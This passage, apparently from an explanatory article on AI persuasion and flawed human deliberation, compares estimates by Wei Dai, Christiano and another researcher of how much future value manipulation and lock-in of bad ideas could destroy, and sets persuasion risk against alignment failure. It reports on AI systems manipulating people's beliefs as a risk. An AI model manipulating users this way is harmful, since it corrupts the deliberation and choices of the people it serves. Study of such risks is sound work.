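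Computer-checked proofs would help with only some moral questions. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are right. It would be safer for an AI to present several moral theories with the best objections to each, and for people to postpone any irreversible decision that depended on one of them. But this would protect people only if they waited, and they might find a theory so convincing that they came to believe waiting was wrong.

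### How much value might be lost

In 2021, Wei Dai estimated that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. His estimate included losses from people who never recover from bad ideas and from people who ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that avoidable failures would reduce the future's potential value by 10 percent and harder ones by another 10 percent. He thought pressure from competitors might halve the avoidable losses but would not prevent most of the hard ones.

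These are personal estimates, and they cover much more than manipulation, since people can also talk themselves into bad ideas. Christiano attributed most of the avoidable loss to people's ability to lock in a poor view. His lower figure therefore depends heavily on when people gain that ability and whether societies restrict it.

The researcher who suggested warnings about one-sided letters gave a much lower figure for persuasion alone. He guessed that AI persuasion was about 100 times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) than a failure to align AI with its users' intentions. That would put the persuasion risk at about 1 in 1,000 if the alignment risk were 10 percent. Wei Dai thought the alignment risk was only one to five times as large as the persuasion risk.

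Part of the gap arises because they counted different things. The researcher, who called his numbers "very fake", counted only catastrophes that people could have prevented by solving just the problem of persuasion. He expected a society too disorganized to cope with persuasion to fail at something else anyway, so such a society would add little to his total even if manipulation had done it great harm.

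Christiano was more optimistic than Wei Dai and gave these problems a lower priority. But he considered the problem that people might lose value through bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed in 2021 that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.
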